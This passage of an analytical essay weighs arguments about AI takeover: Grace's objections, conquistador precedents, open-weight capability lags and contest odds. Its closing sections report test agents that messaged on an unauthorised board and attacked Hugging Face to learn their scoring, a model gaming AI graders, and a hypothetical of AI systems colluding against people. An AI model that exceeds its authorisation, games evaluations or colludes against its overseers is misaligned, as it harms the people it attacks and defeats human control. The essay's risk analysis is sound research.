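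Defenders of the narrow-range argument sometimes say that people are too similar in ability for its effects to show. Grace, like AI Impacts, replies that the human range is wide compared with the range below it. In chess, she estimates that the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, and that amateur play and random moves differ by between 400 and 2,800.

### What one clever agent can buy

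Grace also questions whether greater ability would bring great power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and their willingness to trade with him.

If Bob were twice as clever, he could earn more and buy a larger share of what his society makes. But he would not have telephones and medicines twice as good as everyone else's, because one person adds almost nothing to a society's technology. Grace expects the same to hold for an AI system somewhat more able than any human. It would probably sell its work, and if people owned the system, they would receive the proceeds.

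This is a good argument about a single system not far above human level. Grace says it does not rule out great progress by a group of AI systems more capable together than a large number of people. The argument also depends on the system accepting the terms people offer it. A system that could steal money or computing time would not need wages to accumulate resources, though it would have to avoid detection for long enough to use them.

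### Firms and states

Grace's most striking objection is that the usual case for AI risk proves too much, because it applies to corporations as well. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual. The same reasoning therefore implies that they will take control of the future. People do worry about corporations, but few expect them to wipe out humanity.

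The gap between a large organisation and a person can be enormous. Grace mentions the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 100,000 people for several years. It outnumbered a single scientist by about 100,000 to one, while Shockley's ratio between the fastest and slowest producers of research was about fifty to one. If the project took three years, it used 300,000 years of work, or 7,500 40-year careers. Grace points out that it still needed a vast amount of work after John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined.

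Her objection can be extended from corporations to states. India has over 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, a ratio of roughly 140,000 to one, and both have a seat at the United Nations. A supermarket chain with two million employees may operate on the same street as a family bakery. If parties can coexist despite gaps this large, a large gap alone does not seem to lead to domination.

But a group with many times more people is not always that many times more capable, because members' abilities add up for some tasks and not for others, as with the allies in a contest function. In a footnote, Grace supposes that the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve a level 10 problem, and the first machine to do so surpasses all of society while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. On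 tasks like this, a corporation is only as capable as its cleverest employee.

Like Hobbes's sovereign, large organisations depend on the people they might threaten. A company that decided to poison the water supply would need help from chemists, drivers and accountants, who drink that water too. Some would refuse, and others would call the police. An AI system with enough robots of its own would not need human help.

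Grace anticipates such replies and accepts that corporations may be safe because they are made up of people, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. But she argues that the case for AI risk must then include these conditions, since a large advantage in capability is not enough. This seems right, and it means an AI system's score on a test of strategy would be less informative about risk than a list of the things it could not do without human help.

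Firms, states and individuals also coexist less peacefully than the objection suggests. States tax their citizens, imprison them and send them to war, and individuals can live alongside a state only by obeying it. Larger states have absorbed many small ones, so the states that exist today are the survivors. Corporations have conquered territory too. The English East India Company, a trading firm founded in 1600, came to rule much of India and in the early nineteenth century had an army of about 200,000 men, larger than those of most states. Most of its soldiers were Indian, so its dependence on local people did not prevent the conquest.

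### Conquest without greater intelligence

Grace knows of no reason to think that an agent with more intelligence but fewer resources must win in the end. The chess program Leela could often make up for a missing rook, but chess has fixed rules and no third parties. In some historical cases, very small forces defeated very large ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, described three conquests by small forces in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with one or two thousand men, took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal. These ports dominated much of the Indian Ocean trade.

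Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors started with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves. Their weapons and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. He concludes that a small AI system taking over a large part of the world is less far-fetched than it sounds.

Historians give native allies much of the credit for the Spanish conquests. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises disease and divisions among the native peoples, along with steel weapons. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then swept through the city and killed the new emperor. Cortés returned with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the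 end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and peoples the Incas had recently subdued joined him.

On this view, the argument from numbers holds for Mexico, because the larger army won and Cortés had brought most of it over to his side. Disease explains less about Afonso, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries. But his conquests were also more limited. He held ports and sea routes but not the land behind them, and he failed to take Aden and Calicut.

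Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons and hopes. Eight years later, four of them reached Mexico. Successful expeditions alone are not enough to estimate a small force's chance of success.

The conquerors had better information than the people they defeated, but nothing suggests that they had better brains. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for a quarter of a century, and Pizarro knew that Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler. Atahualpa probably knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, and he came to meet the Spaniards with attendants who were mostly unarmed. If capability means how well someone plans and predicts, Pizarro's experience may have made him more capable than Atahualpa that day.

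These conquests weaken the narrow-range argument in one respect. According to that argument, people's similar abilities keep them from dominating one another, but the conquerors dominated people of similar ability. If intelligence matters less than disease, allies and timing, as the conquests may suggest, there is reason to doubt that an intelligent machine would win through intelligence alone.

The same cases make human pluralism look less secure than the argument assumes. If a few hundred people can bring down an empire without any great cognitive advantage, an AI system might not need one either. Like Cortés, it could offer to help one side in an existing conflict. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to accept his offer, but they too became subjects of Spain.

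Rough equality still limited the power of any one conqueror over the others. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and in 1541 followers of a rival stabbed Pizarro to death in his palace in Lima. Neither man could dominate other Spaniards for long, because they had the same weapons and knowledge and could find allies of their own.

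## How quickly capability gaps close

A common reply to the narrow-range argument is that no machine or developer will stay far ahead for long, because however capable the best system becomes, rivals will soon have one almost as good. On this view, AI developers will be like the Spanish conquerors, who had rivals with the same weapons.

Open-weight models make this reply fairly easy to test. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, copy and modify the model. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private and sell access. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

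### Three months or eight

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that model. The lag, which is the time since that date, averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

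The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models only on hacking, using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated computer networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects. Of two later estimates, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

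| Measured by | When | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | The best each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
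| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. GLM-5.2 did worse at attacking networks than at short tasks. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan, and it treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

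The measured lag also depends on how "matching" is defined. Epoch AI reran its calculation many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the usual lag.

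Most of these figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the real gap would be nearly eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep the questions secret by running Chinese models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

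A good test score does not guarantee that a model is useful for work either. By Raschka's method, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think two 2026 models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

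These measurements support the claim that open models catch up within a year, but they do not show that the lag is steadily shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly.

### How a capability spreads

Rivals learn which methods work from published research, and engineers who change jobs bring unpublished know-how with them. Even an announcement without technical details helps, because rivals learn that the goal is achievable and worth funding.

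A rival can also imitate a model without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, it collects many answers from the stronger model and trains its own model on them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made great leaps this way, though several of them deny it. Distillation can shorten the lag but cannot easily remove it, because the imitator has to wait until the stronger model is available. The leader can also make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning and blocking suspicious customers.

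Falling costs bring a capability to people who could never have developed it themselves. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance within a year.

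Some knowledge is hard to copy by any of these routes. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody can steal the method because nobody knows all of it. It consists of small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom use them without noticing. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to separate, have built up a similar stock of tricks over four decades.

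Smith suggests that AI could help other firms catch up. An American refinery could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. An AI system would then propose small changes, and the refinery would keep those that worked. Smith thinks rediscovering the tricks this way would take speed and a lot of data more than exceptional intelligence.

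This is a forecast, and Smith does not cite a plant that has done it. He also expects AI to speed up the leading firms, so a lagging firm would catch up only if it improved faster than they did. That is plausible where the leader is already close to the best possible process. In a field with a lot of room for improvement, such as AI itself, the leader could use the same tool to move further ahead.

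### The same lag, a wider gap

The lag measures how late a follower is, not how much less capable it is in the meantime. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, stalled after about step 11, level with a closed model less than seven months older. But AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed all 32 steps in six of its ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

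The same thing can happen with general ability. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

Test scores, like IQ points, have no true zero, so they can't show how many times better one model is than another. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 on one Artificial Analysis index and by 368 to 337 on another. Its score was 38% higher on the first index but 9% higher on the second.

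Task length does have a true zero. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If horizons double every D months and a follower is L months behind on the same curve, the leader is L/D doublings ahead, so

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(L/D)

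The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter. Help Net Security reports a later estimate of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. It also reports AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for hacking, down from the eight months AISI estimated in November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 hacking tasks.

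With a lag of four months, these doubling times give the following gaps:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Leader's horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, software, 2019–2025 | 1.5 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 1.6 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | Round figure close to recent readings | 2 |
| 2.9 months | METR, software, since 2024 | 2.6 |
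| 1 month | Imagined | 16 |

Lyptus also found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. This was also its estimate of how long horizons take to double, so the closed models' horizon was about twice as long. The best closed models in its tests could do tasks that take an expert about three hours, which would put the open ones at about an hour and a half.

A gap can therefore widen while the lag shrinks. Suppose the lag falls from eight months to four while the doubling time falls from eight months to two. The leader's advantage then grows from twofold to fourfold. The gap stays the same only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

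The formula assumes steady progress, but real progress comes in jumps. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend by so much that AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. They also solved nearly all of AISI's longest short-form tasks, which leaves little room to measure later models on the same test.

Task length also doesn't measure power. A system that can finish a 16-hour programming job is not necessarily twice as good at winning allies as one that can finish an 8-hour job. If task length did count as strength in Tullock's contest formula, a 2-fold lead would win 67% of the time at m = 1, and a 16-fold lead would win 94%. At m = 0.25, even the 16-fold lead would win only 67% of the time. A lag of a few months could therefore be harmless or decisive, depending on the doubling time, which keeps changing, and on m, which nobody has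 measured.

### How leaders pull ahead

Leading developers do not always release their best models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that their figures miss private models. If a developer has a model for three months before the public sees anything as good, a four-month lag measured from public releases is really seven months. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the leader's advantage rises from 1.9 times to 3.2 times. Developers of open models have unreleased models too, so the true correction is probably smaller.

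Withholding a model also keeps rivals from distilling it. AISI thinks this helps defenders, who can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. A wider gap between developers gives defenders more time, so it can protect the public for a while, provided the leader can be trusted.

Computing power is another advantage. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex process five times as much text per task, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend, which is more than the whole lag of open models. A follower with plenty of chips could make up for an inferior model by running it longer, but the leaders usually have more chips.

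Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why cheaper computing need not remove this advantage. As chips and training methods improve, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), but each developer can also get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

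Suppose it takes 1,000 chips to train a certain model, and a leader has 10,000 chips while a follower has 500. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same model takes only 100 chips, and the follower can build it. But the leader's chips can now do what 100,000 did before, so the leader moves on to a model that the follower still lacks the chips to train. The leader still has 20 times the follower's computing power. The follower catches up fully only on tasks where extra computing no longer helps.

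Governments can widen capability gaps. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and that the developer of the GLM models has allegedly delayed releases as a result. A forthcoming chip from China's Huawei has about a twenty-fifth of the top speed of Nvidia's newest chip on comparable low-precision calculations. The article suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, but gives no method for the estimate.

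AI could also speed up AI research, and the leader would have the best AI for the job. Suppose a follower is four months behind and both sides double their horizons every four months, so the leader's horizon is twice as long. The leader's AI then speeds up research enough to cut the leader's doubling time to two months, while the follower's stays at four. After a year, the leader has doubled its horizon six times and the follower three times. The follower is now eight months behind, and the leader's horizon is 16 times as long.

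The evidence that this has begun is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the total time. The remaining steps, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, might be the hardest to shorten. Followers would also get research help from their own models, somewhat later. But if everyone sped up together and the lag stayed at four months, the capability gap would still widen, as the last row of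 the table of doubling times shows.

### Rival developers and everyone else

Even very fast diffusion would not settle the narrow-range argument, because AI systems that are evenly matched with each other could still be far more capable than people. Diffusion narrows the gaps between developers and between AI systems, but it narrows the gap between AI systems and people only if people can direct the systems they hold.

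There is some evidence that they can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. People facing a hostile AI system thus had help from another one, which did not have to be the best in the world. AISI points out that the holder of an open model can run it privately and adapt it, and that the developer cannot change it or take it away.

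The models also put up little resistance in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but usually complied after a few more attempts. This is bad for security, but it suggests that people who have an open model can get it to do what they ask.

AI systems that follow instructions also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree about who gains as AI spreads, but both assume that the systems follow instructions.

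The break-in is evidence against that assumption. OpenAI owned the agents, had tried to isolate them from one another and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so this was not an attempt to seize power. But if a leading developer could not direct its own agents during a test, a hospital may not do better.

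Less dramatic failures are common too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. This is one reviewer's opinion of one model, and a model can misunderstand its user without being hostile. Still, skill at solving problems and willingness to follow directions evidently do not always improve together.

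Tullock's formula gives an idea of how much this matters. With m = 1, a hostile AI system of strength 2 beats a united group of ten AI systems held by people, each of strength 1, 17% of the time. If five of the ten do nothing, the hostile system wins 29% of the time. If those five join it, perhaps because AI systems can keep agreements among themselves that leave people out, it wins 58% of the time.

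People would be fairly safe if such failures were independent. If each of the ten systems had a 10% chance of failing its owner, the chance of five or more failing together would be only about 0.2%. But a follower that trains its model on a leader's answers may copy the leader's faults along with its skills. If all ten systems shared a fault that had a 10% chance of causing a failure in a crisis, there would be a 10% chance of people losing all ten at once. Distillation, one of the main ways rivals catch up, could therefore make people less secure even as it narrows the gap between developers.
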